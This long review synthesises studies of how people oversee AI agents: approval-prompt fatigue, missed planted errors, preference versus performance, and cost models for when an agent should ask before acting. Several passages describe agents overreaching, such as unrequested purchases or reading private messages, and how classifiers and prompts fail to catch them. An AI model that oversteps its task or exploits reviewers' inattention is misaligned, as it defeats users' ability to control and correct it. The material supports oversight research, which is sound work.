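| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when approving a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the figures in the last three rows, and the counts above them are calculated from their averages. People found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display but caught the same number. The small difference in accuracy comes from two correct answers that people rejected with the old display. With the new display, people were more confident when they approved a wrong answer (4.8) than when they caught one (4.2). The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements reassured people, even though some of the ticks were wrong.

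The study had only 12 participants, so it could have missed a real improvement in accuracy. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.52 to 0.94 standard deviations. The evidence for the other effects is also weak. The interval for the time saved in catching errors includes zero, and the one for confidence in wrong approvals only just excludes it, at 0.01 to 1.88. Participants could also do the task themselves, which may have reduced the differences between the displays. Several said they wouldn't go to so much trouble in everyday life.

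A detection rate of 54% is still low for people who had minutes to check an answer and no other task. Half of the answers were wrong, so errors were common enough for people to expect them. If rare errors are as easy to overlook in finished work as they seem to be in approval prompts, people reviewing a more reliable agent would catch a smaller share of its errors.

### Seeing an action without recognising a problem

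In all of these studies, people often let the error through even though the evidence was in front of them. Anthropic's testers had the dangerous command on the screen. Many of Tang and colleagues' participants let the agent continue at the point where it would have asked them. Chen and colleagues concluded from what their participants said that intervention depended both on which controls people had and on whether they could tell that a risky moment called for their judgement. If this is the main obstacle, showing people which parts need a decision will help more than showing them more of what an agent does.

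Such misses have two possible explanations. A person may read a command and fail to see what is wrong with it, or may approve it without reading it. The first clearly happened in the aquarium task, where the participant who noticed the unofficial website didn't treat it as a reason to stop. Anthropic's result fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. Testers who approve a clearly dangerous command after fifty harmless ones have probably stopped reading, so a better explanation of the command wouldn't help them.

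Some of the evidence suggests that people missed problems because they hadn't seen the relevant information, rather than because they saw it and failed to recognize a problem. Tang and colleagues' participants who looked only at the agent's chosen product never saw the manipulative claims about other products. In the aquarium task, the three people who missed the estimated price may not have opened the part of the record that mentioned it. A display that showed these people the missing information could have been enough.

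The finding would be in doubt if people caught most errors once a display made them clearly visible, without any hint that something was wrong. The nearest test so far is Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' new display, which highlighted relevant evidence but didn't increase the number of errors people caught. However, some of its green ticks were misleading, and 24 wrong answers per display are too few to be conclusive. The finding would also be in doubt if developers working on their own projects, with something to lose, caught most planted errors. The studies with the clearest detection rates used tasks that participants hadn't chosen themselves.

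Anthropic could separate the explanations by adding one question to its experiment, asking each tester right after the dangerous prompt what the command would have done. Testers who couldn't answer hadn't taken in the command, and would need fewer prompts or a reason to read them. Testers who described the command correctly but had still approved it would need help judging it.

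## Checking whether people who want more control oversee better

The idea that wanting control goes with good oversight combines three claims, any of which can be true while the other two are false. The first is that people who want more control catch more errors than people who want less. The second is that the same person catches more errors when they feel more careful or more in control than usual. The third is that the designs people prefer lead to better oversight than the designs they like less.

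Suppose Ines, Tom and Ruth oversee the same agent on Monday and Tuesday. Each morning they rate how much control they want over it that day, from 1 to 5. An experimenter plants ten errors in the agent's work each day.

| | Control wanted on Monday | Errors caught on Monday | Control wanted on Tuesday | Errors caught on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 1 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Tom | 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
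| Ruth | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Ruth wants the most control and catches the fewest errors. Perhaps she is a beginner who worries about the agent, while Ines has programmed for years and spots most problems quickly. But each of the three catches two more errors on the day they want more control. A researcher who compared the three people would conclude that wanting control goes with worse oversight, but comparing each person's two days would lead to the opposite conclusion.

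On Wednesday the agent starts by showing them a plan they can edit. All three like this much better, but they check the work less closely after approving the plan, and each catches one fewer error than on Tuesday. The design they prefer has made their oversight worse, even though each of them still oversees better on days when they want more control.

Typing shows the same pattern. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have practised more, but anyone who types faster than usual makes more mistakes.

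### What people say they want

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults who had used AI how much of a task they would hand over to an agent. Each person rated nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, on a scale from 0 (none of it) to 4 (the entire task). People wanted the agent to do the entire task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%. The average rating was highest for travel (2.40) and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51).

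Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much automation people wanted. For each extra point of trust on a five-point scale, they wanted about half a point more automation. After controlling for other factors, Wheeler and colleagues found that people who thought a task needed more collaboration with the AI did not want less of it automated. Wanting to stay involved is therefore different from wanting the agent to do less, and researchers can't use a measure of one as a measure of the other.

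People also described in their own words how they would like the AI to do each task. One wanted it to find times for an appointment but to "ask for my approval before confirming". Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a human stays somewhat involved or has the final say. Their counts give only modest support for the part about the final say, since 8.8% of the answers mentioned review, approval, choice or an override, while 48% asked the AI to carry out the task itself. But the question was about how the AI should do the task, so people who took their right to approve for granted may not have mentioned it.

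Many more people want to approve an AI's actions when a researcher asks them about it directly. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 people, most of whom were students and used chatbots daily. About 67% agreed that they preferred to approve a chatbot's actions before it acted automatically.

Pyae also asked how much in control these people felt. Those who wanted approval more strongly felt slightly more in control, but the correlation was only 0.19, which means one answer accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the other. People who said they double-checked a chatbot's information felt no more in control than those who didn't (a correlation of 0.06). Each measure was a single question, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. Still, the results are a reason not to use how much control people feel as a measure of how much they want, or to use either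 as a measure of whether they check.

These surveys were mostly about chatbots or imagined agents. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use a real agent, OpenClaw, which can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The students used it to find a payment deadline, email a professor, compare internship offers, plan two days of work and check which version of an assignment to submit. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting.

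The email task averaged 4.65, while the other four averaged between 2.40 and 2.85. All 20 students named sending without a confirmation step as the riskiest part of the email task, including one who had told the agent to send the message once it was written. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, in which the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without permission.

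They suggest that people want to be asked for approval more when an action is irreversible and visible to others than when the stakes are high. The assignment task had the highest stakes but the lowest rating for wanting approval. But in that task the agent only identified a file, and the student could check it before submitting anything. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't separate irreversibility from the other differences between the tasks. The students also rated the email as the agent's least successful work, at 3.70 out of 5, so some of the regret may have been dissatisfaction with the email itself.

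People want different amounts of control over different actions. A student who would let an agent search a folder without asking may insist on approving an email. To predict who will catch bad emails, researchers should therefore measure how much control people want over emails, not over agents in general. Pochampally and colleagues didn't test whether students who wanted to approve the email would have noticed a mistake in it.

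### What people do with the control they have

People's behaviour depends heavily on what the agent asks them to approve. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, users approve about 97% of single prompts but reject 39% of plans, so they don't approve everything out of habit. A plan gives them something to disagree with, and it is easy to change because the agent hasn't done any work yet.

A programmer may reject a plan without having found an error in it, though, after thinking of a better idea or realizing from the plan that the original request was unclear. The two figures also come from different situations, since people are more likely to ask for a plan when a task is complicated. The figures show that people take part more in planning, but not that they are better at finding errors.

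Users' behaviour also changes with experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of Claude Code let it run without approval prompts in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose above 40% among people with around 750 sessions. Over the same range, interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to about 9%. Experienced users would therefore seem to have given up control if judged only by approvals, but to have taken more of it if judged only by interruptions.

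The most likely explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead interrupt when something looks wrong. This could be better oversight if they have learned which moments matter, or worse if the agent does damage before they interrupt it or if they interrupt more only because they give it harder tasks. To tell which, Anthropic would need to know which interruptions were justified and which errors users didn't interrupt.

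Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked people about their reasons. They interviewed 18 software practitioners who used AI agents and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Among those 107:

| What people said about permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| They check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
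| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They refuse blanket permission and want the agent to ask each time | 22.4% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |

Some interviewees gave the agent blanket approval but kept certain commands, credentials or sensitive code off limits. One said clicking every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". Another, with three hours to deliver some work, planned to read nothing and only test whether it ran.

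Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so a system shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference. This is an important objection to agents that use past clicks to infer how much freedom their user wants. A programmer who approves forty commands in a row may want the agent to stop asking, or may want to read the commands but have no time.

Salerno and colleagues report each survey answer as a share of the whole group, so we can't tell from their figures whether the 22.4% who insist on being asked each time are also the people who read carefully. People also tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are. In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully.

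### Whether feeling careful goes with catching errors

Dissanayake and colleagues made the fullest comparison between how people judge their own oversight and how well they do it. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, some of whom said they could keep prompting and approving without thinking about the content. One described noticing this only when the AI cited an article that didn't exist. The researchers then designed an experiment to test whether people could tell when their oversight was failing.

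Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks. In two others, its code failed an automatic check and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a defect that neither the check nor a comment revealed. Participants knew the check covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent. They moved on when the check passed and they were satisfied.

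One task was to add up a customer's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither the example that came with the task nor a test with a cancelled charge would reveal this. But a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the balance wasn't zero.

People found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. They chose 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they had missed the defect. In the first round of three tasks, their average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. Their confidence was therefore a poor guide to whether the code was right.

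#### Differences between people

More skilled programmers tended to oversee better (the correlation was 0.34, with a p-value of 0.041). Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The size of the difference is very uncertain, because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and each faced only two silent defects. The direction of the difference fits Bainbridge's argument that overseers need the knowledge to do the job themselves.

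Experience with AI agents showed no such link. People who often gave agents long tasks were no more thorough, and no better at finding silent defects, than people who rarely did. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but it doesn't support the idea that people learn to oversee agents just by using them. One possible explanation is that people can't learn from defects they never notice.

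#### The same person at different times

Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions. This rating was more informative than confidence, but only for comparing one person's tasks with each other. When a person's rating was higher than their own average, they had usually spent longer on the task and run more tests. But people who generally gave high ratings did not spend more time on the tasks, or run the code more often, than people who generally gave low ones, apparently because people use the scale differently.

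Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. Ten rated themselves more thorough on that task, four gave both tasks the same rating and one rated themselves less thorough on it. As with the wish for control in the invented example, comparing a person's thoroughness across tasks gives a different answer from comparing people with each other.

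Participants rated their thoroughness after the task, so finding the bug may have made them feel thorough, rather than thoroughness helping them find it. They also spent longer on tasks where they resolved the defect (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 where they didn't), but some of the extra time must have gone into fixing it.

#### Activity without useful checking

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test. In 40 cases they checked something that could go wrong with that particular task, and in 35 they produced evidence that would have exposed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects after general checks or after reading the code. Most failures therefore happened because people checked the wrong thing, for example by running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its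 work.

The amount of typing and mouse movement didn't distinguish tasks where people fixed the defect from those where they missed it. People spent 62% of the time not typing in the successful tasks, compared with 43% in the others, possibly because they were reading or thinking. This is a problem for measuring oversight from logs, because a count of clicks and edits could rank a careful reader below someone who keeps asking the agent whether everything is fine.

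After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. In the second round they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, and their confidence hardly changed, but they recognised defects more often. The feedback may have taught them what to look for, but they had also had more practice and, as one of them said, now had reason to expect a trap.

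A visible failure may have a similar but brief effect. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the check had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the difference could be much smaller in a larger study.

Feeling confident or thorough is different from wanting control. A programmer may be confident because they trust the agent, and would happily let it work alone. Another may be thorough because their employer demands it, but would rather not be involved. Dissanayake and colleagues show that feeling confident about oversight is a poor guide to performance, while feeling thorough is a fair guide when people are compared with themselves. Wanting control could predict performance as poorly as confidence does or as well as thoroughness does.

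### Whether the designs people prefer work better

Jakob Nielsen and Jonathan Levy reviewed earlier comparisons of systems in *Measuring Usability: Preference vs. Performance* (1994) and found that people usually performed better with the systems they preferred, although in some cases they preferred one that was measurably worse for them. Anthony Andre and Christopher Wickens gathered examples of such exceptions in *When Users Want What's NOT Best for Them* (1995).

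People's preferences are likely to agree less with their performance when the task is oversight. People come to dislike a program when they notice that it is slow or makes them start again, but the errors they miss don't lower their opinion of it. For example, a user can like an agent more every day for a month while it sends wrong prices to customers, and learn of the errors only when a customer complains.

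For confirmation points, preference and performance do seem to agree. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) starts from the problem that small error rates add up. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without error only about 35% of the time. If the user checks only at the end, they may have to search all ten steps for the first mistake, correct it and wait while the agent redoes everything after it. If they check after every step, they spend most of their time confirming steps that were fine.

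The paper presents a method for choosing the checkpoints that minimise the user's expected time. In simplified form, the expected cost of the next stretch of work is

$$t_{\text{confirm}} + P(\text{error})\times\left(t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{correct}} + t_{\text{redo}}\right),$$

plus the expected time for whatever work remains after it. A longer stretch needs fewer confirmations, but an error in it is more likely and takes longer to find and redo. The method works backwards from the last step to find the cheapest set of checkpoints, and it can give each step its own error rate and cost.

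Forty-eight people then tried both arrangements on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. About 81% preferred intermediate checkpoints, which gave them more control, to a single check at the end. The checkpoints also cut task completion time by about 13.5%.

But participants could feel the benefit, because they spent less time waiting for the agent to redo its work. The calculation also assumes that users can always tell whether a step is right when they look at it. If a user recognises only half of the errors, the other half pass through the checkpoint, and the agent then treats the work up to that point as correct. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so participants had good reason to look for one. The study is good evidence that checkpoints save time, but it does not establish whether they help people notice errors they would otherwise miss.

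#### Plans that people like but rarely edit

In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of an agent that builds spreadsheets in Microsoft Excel. In "Act Mode" the agent started work at once. In "Plan Mode" it asked questions and proposed a plan of up to seven steps, which the user could edit, reorder or run in part. Twenty-four people used both versions, with a different task of the same type for each version. Half of the task types involved creating something, such as a household budget, and half involved analysing data, such as choosing a holiday from a long list of destinations.

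Participants preferred Plan Mode on almost every question about creativity and collaboration, including how well they could communicate with the agent and steer it towards their goals. Fourteen of the 24 said they liked being able to edit or rearrange the plan, but only two participants edited it directly. Ten changed the first plan in some way, including by requesting changes in the chat.

The spreadsheets had similar features in both modes, and people were about equally satisfied with them. Twenty-two were very satisfied with their Plan Mode spreadsheet and 23 with the other. Plan Mode took slightly longer, 10.4 minutes on average against 8.8. But people spent fewer rounds refining a finished spreadsheet, 1.4 instead of 2.2, mainly because they had already answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions.

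Kumar and colleagues call the value of these unused features "control without action". They may be right that people benefit from knowing they could step in, much as Bainbridge's operators valued the skill to run the plant by hand. But participants in Plan Mode mostly answered the agent's questions, so the agent decided which issues came up. Somebody who answers four questions about a budget may feel they have shaped it and not think of an issue the agent never raised.

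Not everyone preferred Plan Mode. People who analysed data were much more divided than people who created something. Nine participants who usually gave detailed instructions at the start enjoyed Act Mode more. One said that if planning took so much effort, "I might as well just do that myself". Only the introduction to Plan Mode included a demonstration of features, which may have made Plan Mode seem more impressive. Kumar and colleagues work at Microsoft, which has since released a version of Plan Mode in Excel.

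The experiment had no planted errors, so it measured what the finished spreadsheets contained rather than how many errors people caught. People preferred a design with more control, although the output was much the same. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues that found a similar result for data analysis. People felt more in control when they had tools for steering the AI, but they did the task no better.

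The experiments that did measure error-catching also give little reason to rely on preference. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, a new display made people more confident in their wrong approvals but didn't help them catch more errors. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, no strategy was best on every measure.

#### Rules that people write themselves

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives the clearest sign that more nominal control can mean less protection. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, an airport trip and some tidying up afterwards. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

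One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that an AI model had referred to them, including all seven overreaching ones. A third group first set their own rules for four categories of action (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information), choosing for each whether the agent could always go ahead, had to ask, or could never do it. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

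| | Approved every action | Decided what the AI model referred | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Approval prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching actions approved when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The group that wrote its own rules blocked the fewest overreaching actions. After adjustment, the gap with the group that approved everything was 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The gap with the second group was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. People in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, with no reliable difference between them, so how much control they felt did not indicate which group was letting more through.

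People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Rules allowed only 15 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. In the other 133 cases, the agent asked and the person said yes. Yan describes this as a gap between preference and commitment: choosing "ask" keeps every option open but postpones the decision.

It is harder to explain why people who had written rules approved more. Fatigue is an unlikely reason, because they saw fewer prompts than the group that approved everything. Selection could explain part of the difference, since people who chose "never" for a category didn't see those actions. It can't explain all of it, because this group also let more through in total. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risks, but Yan's experiment doesn't test this.

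Two features of the study weaken the comparison. Yan assigned the first participants at random but later recruited more people only for the group that wrote rules, so the groups may have differed from the start. The seven overreaching actions also may not all have been mistakes. Even in the most protective group, 88% of people approved one of them, a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Someone who approved a $12 travel insurance policy may have missed that the agent was exceeding its task, or may have wanted the insurance. A more convincing test would use actions that nearly everyone would regret, such as sending the user's passport number to a stranger.

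### How to test the question directly

Yan's study also comes closest to measuring both how much control people want and how well the same people catch errors. Before the simulated day, each participant looked at two examples in each of the four categories and chose whether the agent should act automatically, ask first or never do it. Yan then checked whether the outcome of each action matched what the person had wanted, and it did about three quarters of the time. This check doesn't show whether people who want more control catch more errors.

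No published study appears to have correlated how much control people want over AI agents with how well they oversee them, although research on older automation may well contain something similar. Such a study wouldn't be hard to run, and the studies so far suggest how to design it.

#### What to measure

The experimenter should first ask participants how much control they want over the kinds of action they will later oversee, because the same person can want to approve emails but not file searches. Several questions would be better than one. Asking participants to make a trade-off, such as accepting a slower agent in exchange for more approval prompts, would be better still, since almost everyone will say yes to more control if they don't have to give anything up for it.

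Participants would then oversee an agent whose work contained planted errors, some obvious and some silent. The experimenter would have to decide in advance what counts as an error, ideally by asking other people whether they would want the agent to act that way. During the session, participants would need to rate separately how much control they feel they have and how thoroughly they are checking, before they learn how they have done or reach the next error. Asking only afterwards would leave the same doubt as in Dissanayake and colleagues' study.

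The experimenter should also record false rejections and compare people's sensitivity ($d'$), because those who want a lot of control may reject more of everything, good or bad.

#### How many people and how many errors

For a correlation of size $r$, the number of people needed is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\tanh^{-1}(r)}\right)^2 + 3,$$

where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the correlation if it exists. A correlation of 0.3 needs about 85 people, one of 0.2 about 194 and one of 0.1 about 780. With 194 people and an observed correlation of zero, the confidence interval would run from about −0.14 to 0.14. That would be enough to tell a company that asking users how much control they want is a poor way to find good overseers.

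These figures assume that the study measures each person's ability accurately. With only one or two planted errors per person, it can't, because luck decides much of the score. Suppose people's true detection rates average 50% and typically differ from that by 20 percentage points. With two planted errors per person, only about 28% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. A true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.16, and the study would need more than 300 people. With 20 planted errors per person, the correlation would appear as 0.27, and the study would need about 110 people.

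If one action in three is harmful, people will be on the lookout, as the players of Wauters's game were, but if only one in 20 is, each participant has to review 400 actions to encounter 20 errors. The experimenter could spread these actions over a week or two of ordinary work, which would be more realistic and would provide the repeated measurements needed to compare each person with themselves. The experimenter would subtract each person's average rating and average score from their daily figures, then check whether they caught more errors on days when they felt more careful or more in control.

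#### Separating the person from the design

If people simply used the settings they liked, nobody could tell whether the person or the setting was responsible for the result. Anthropic's comparison of real Claude Code sessions had this problem, because users had chosen their own mode. The remedy is to record which of two settings each person prefers and then assign one at random:

| | Assigned to approve every action | Assigned to approve the plan only |
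|---|---|---|
| **Prefers to approve every action** | Gets the preferred setting | Gets the other setting |
| **Prefers to approve the plan only** | Gets the other setting | Gets the preferred setting |

Comparing the rows shows whether people who want more control oversee better. Comparing the columns shows which setting works better for everybody. Comparing the cases where people got their preferred setting with those where they didn't shows whether it helps to give people what they want. This last comparison matters most to a company considering whether to let users choose. It would take about 128 people, split evenly, to detect a difference of half a standard deviation in that comparison.

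An even split may be hard to get. In Yan's study, 31 of the 35 people who wrote rules chose "ask" for at least three of the four categories. If nearly everyone prefers to approve every action, the bottom row of the table will be almost empty, and the experimenter will have to screen several hundred people to fill it. The experimenter could recruit experienced users of coding agents, many of whom already let the agent run without prompts. But they tend to know more about programming, so the experimenter should measure skill separately. Otherwise it could look as if a relaxed expert like Ines catches so much because she doesn't want control.

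A first test could use data that already exist. Yan has kept de-identified records of what each of the 113 participants wanted beforehand and which actions they later allowed. With all 113, a correlation of about 0.26 or more would be detectable. But the three groups worked under different rules, so the cleanest comparison is within the 34 people who decided on every action, where only a correlation of about 0.47 or more would be likely to show up.

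## Deciding which actions an agent should take without asking

A designer who knows how much control users want still has to decide which actions an agent should ask about first. Asking takes time, and it prevents harm only if the agent sometimes gets the action wrong and the user would notice. Researchers were working on rules for these decisions long before AI agents could send email.

### When software should act, ask or wait

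In 1999 Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read each email its user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Horvitz's rule is to pick the option with the highest expected utility, meaning the value of each possible outcome to the user, weighted by its probability:

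$$EU(\text{option}) = p\,u(\text{option, wanted}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{option, not wanted}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the user wants the appointment. Suppose the outcomes have these invented values:

| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the appointment | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The program should then do nothing if $p$ is below one third, ask if it is between one third and three quarters, and fill in the appointment if it is higher. These thresholds depend on the stakes. Deleting a colleague's work, for example, might have a value of −5 instead of 0 if the user didn't want it, and the program would then need to be about 97% sure before it acted without asking. Horvitz adds that the threshold for acting should rise when the user is concentrating on something else and fall when the user is in a hurry.

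LookOut could also do only part of a task. If it couldn't work out the time of a meeting, it showed the user the relevant week instead of guessing. Similarly, an email agent can save a draft without sending it.

People know whether they want to schedule a meeting, so they can answer LookOut's question reliably. They are much less reliable when a prompt asks whether a command is safe, and some recent rules for AI agents don't account for this. The rule in *Act or Escalate?* (2026), for example, tells an agent when to act on its own judgement and when to hand the decision to a person, and it assumes that the person never makes a mistake. Handing over always costs the person's time, $c_\ell$, while acting costs $c_w$ only if the agent is wrong, so the agent should hand over when its probability of being right is below $1 - c_\ell/c_w$. If the person's time costs $5 and a mistake costs $100,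 the threshold is 95%.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops that assumption, although it is about agents that pass work to a more capable agent rather than a person. At the last step of a task, the agent should act without asking if its confidence is above $q - \gamma/L$, where $q$ is the reviewer's probability of being right, $\gamma$ is the cost of asking and $L$ is the cost of a mistake. With the same $5 and $100, the threshold is again 95% for a perfect reviewer. It falls to 45% for a reviewer who is right half the time, so an agent that is 60% sure should carry on alone.

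A common rule of thumb, found in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that an agent should ask a person whenever it is unsure, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a set budget. This rule is easy to apply, but under it the agent asks in the same cases whether people would catch nine in ten bad actions or one in twenty.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a method for choosing whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The method uses the probability of a failure, the rates of misses and false alarms for both the person and the machine, and how good or bad the outcomes of correct and incorrect decisions would be. A designer can start with the same quantities to decide whether it is worthwhile for an agent to ask before acting.

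### Listing and sorting the actions

The designer should begin by listing the agent's actions according to their effects. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, point out that two ways of acting can look equally powerful but differ in how far the damage spreads and how easily someone can inspect or reverse it. A mouse click, for example, may confirm a permanent deletion. The list should therefore have entries like "delete a branch on the shared server" rather than "click a button" or "run a command".

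For each action, the designer then records three things:

1. whether anyone can undo it, and for how long
2. how much harm it could do, and to whom
3. whether the user has authorised it.

Authorisation is often the hardest to judge. Anthropic instructs Claude Code's classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and to read "can we fix this?" as a question, not as permission to start. Permission can also go out of date. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that an agent running on a schedule may encounter new policies or affect people nobody had considered, and recommends that lasting permissions come with budget limits and conditions for renewal.

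Claude Code's auto mode is one example of a sorted list of actions. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without asking, because reading changes nothing and the user can reverse the edits. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which has more than twenty default rules for blocking actions such as destroying data, switching off security logs and changing shared resources the agent didn't create.

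Sometimes the agent can answer its own question. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that is missing a piece of information and can either search for it or ask a busy person. The best policy is to search until a certain number of attempts have failed and then ask. While waiting for the answer, the agent should keep searching as long as another attempt is worthwhile. An agent cleaning up old branches can look up who last changed each one, but it can't find out by searching whether the user meant to include the shared branches, so it should ask about that straight away.

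Finally, the designer estimates how often each action goes wrong and how often a person would notice. Logs of actions that users reversed give a rough minimum for the error rate, and the designer can plant errors to measure how often people notice them. If the designer can only guess, trying a low and a high guess will show whether the decision changes.

### What a prompt is worth

Let $h$ be the probability that an action is harmful, $H$ the cost of the harm and $D$ the detection rate. If the agent acts without asking, the expected harm is $hH$. If it asks, the person stops a share $D$ of the harmful actions, so the expected harm falls to $(1-D)hH$. But the prompt takes time, which costs $c$, and the person rejects a share $F$ of the good actions, each at a cost of $R$. Asking is better than acting without asking when

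$$h\,D\,H > c + (1-h)\,F\,R.$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that one action in 1,000 is harmful, that the harm costs $10,000, and that reading an approval prompt takes 20 seconds of a person's time at $60 an hour. Suppose also that people catch 13.6% of harmful actions, the rate Anthropic measured when it planted a dangerous command in testers' sessions. Each prompt then prevents $1.36 of harm on average and costs $0.33 in time. If people also reject 3% of good actions and each rejection wastes two minutes, the average cost per prompt rises by $0.06 to $0.39.

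| Cost of the harm | Detection rate | Harm prevented per prompt | Cost per prompt | Better to ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 13.6% | $1.36 | $0.39 | Yes |
| $1,000 | 13.6% | $0.14 | $0.39 | No |
| $10,000 | 5% | $0.50 | $0.39 | Yes, narrowly |
| $1,000 | 5% | $0.05 | $0.39 | No |

The 5% catch rate is roughly what testers achieved after 50 or more prompts. At that rate, a harmful action has to do about $7,900 of damage before a prompt is worth its cost, compared with about $2,900 at a 13.6% catch rate. The agent's error rate matters just as much. If only one action in 10,000 were harmful, the prompt in the first row would prevent $0.14 of harm, which is less than it costs.

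These are examples, not recommended limits. A user who checks an email to a close colleague may notice far more than 13.6% of bad drafts, and a user who checks unfamiliar commands may notice less than 13.6% of the bad ones. The 13.6% rate may also not apply to a 20-second check, because many of the testers probably clicked much faster than that.

Even when asking first is better than acting without asking, it may be best not to act. In the first row of the table, the person misses 86.4% of harmful actions, so asking first still leaves an expected loss of $8.64 per action. If the action saves the user five minutes, worth $5, acting without asking loses $5 on average and asking first loses about $4. Unless there is a better safeguard, the agent should not take the action, or should do a safer version, such as listing the branches it would have deleted.

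When the user can undo an action, the agent can take it and report it afterward. A report is worth about $h\,D_r\,(H-U)$, where $h$ is the probability that the action is a mistake, $H$ is the harm if the mistake isn't corrected, $D_r$ is the probability that the user notices it from the report in time, and $U$ is the cost of undoing it. Suppose an agent wrongly archives one message in 100, each uncorrected mistake leads to a $40 late fee, and the user would notice half of the mistakes and could restore each message for $1 of effort. Each report is then worth about $0.20. If the user's time is worth $1 a minute, a report that takes three seconds to read costs $0.05. A 20-second prompt with the same detection rate would also prevent about $0.20 of harm, but it would cost at least $0.33.

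### Fewer prompts and more careful reading

The test above treats each prompt separately, but one prompt can make people read the next one less carefully. Suppose a user gets 50 routine prompts and then ten important ones. One action in 1,000 is harmful in each group, but a harmful action costs $100 in the routine group and $10,000 in the important group. Assume the user catches 5% of harmful actions after the routine prompts and would catch 17% without them, the rates Anthropic reports for late and early in a session.

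Removing the routine prompts saves $16.67 of the user's time and gives up at most $0.85 of prevented harm, even if the user would have caught 17% of the routine mistakes. The harm prevented by the ten important prompts rises from $5 to $17. The user therefore saves time and prevents more harm overall, provided that the routine prompts cause the decline, which Anthropic's figures suggest but do not prove.

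Users who get too many prompts can also turn them off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. When a user has disabled prompts, the agent won't ask before running even the rare command that could wipe a database.

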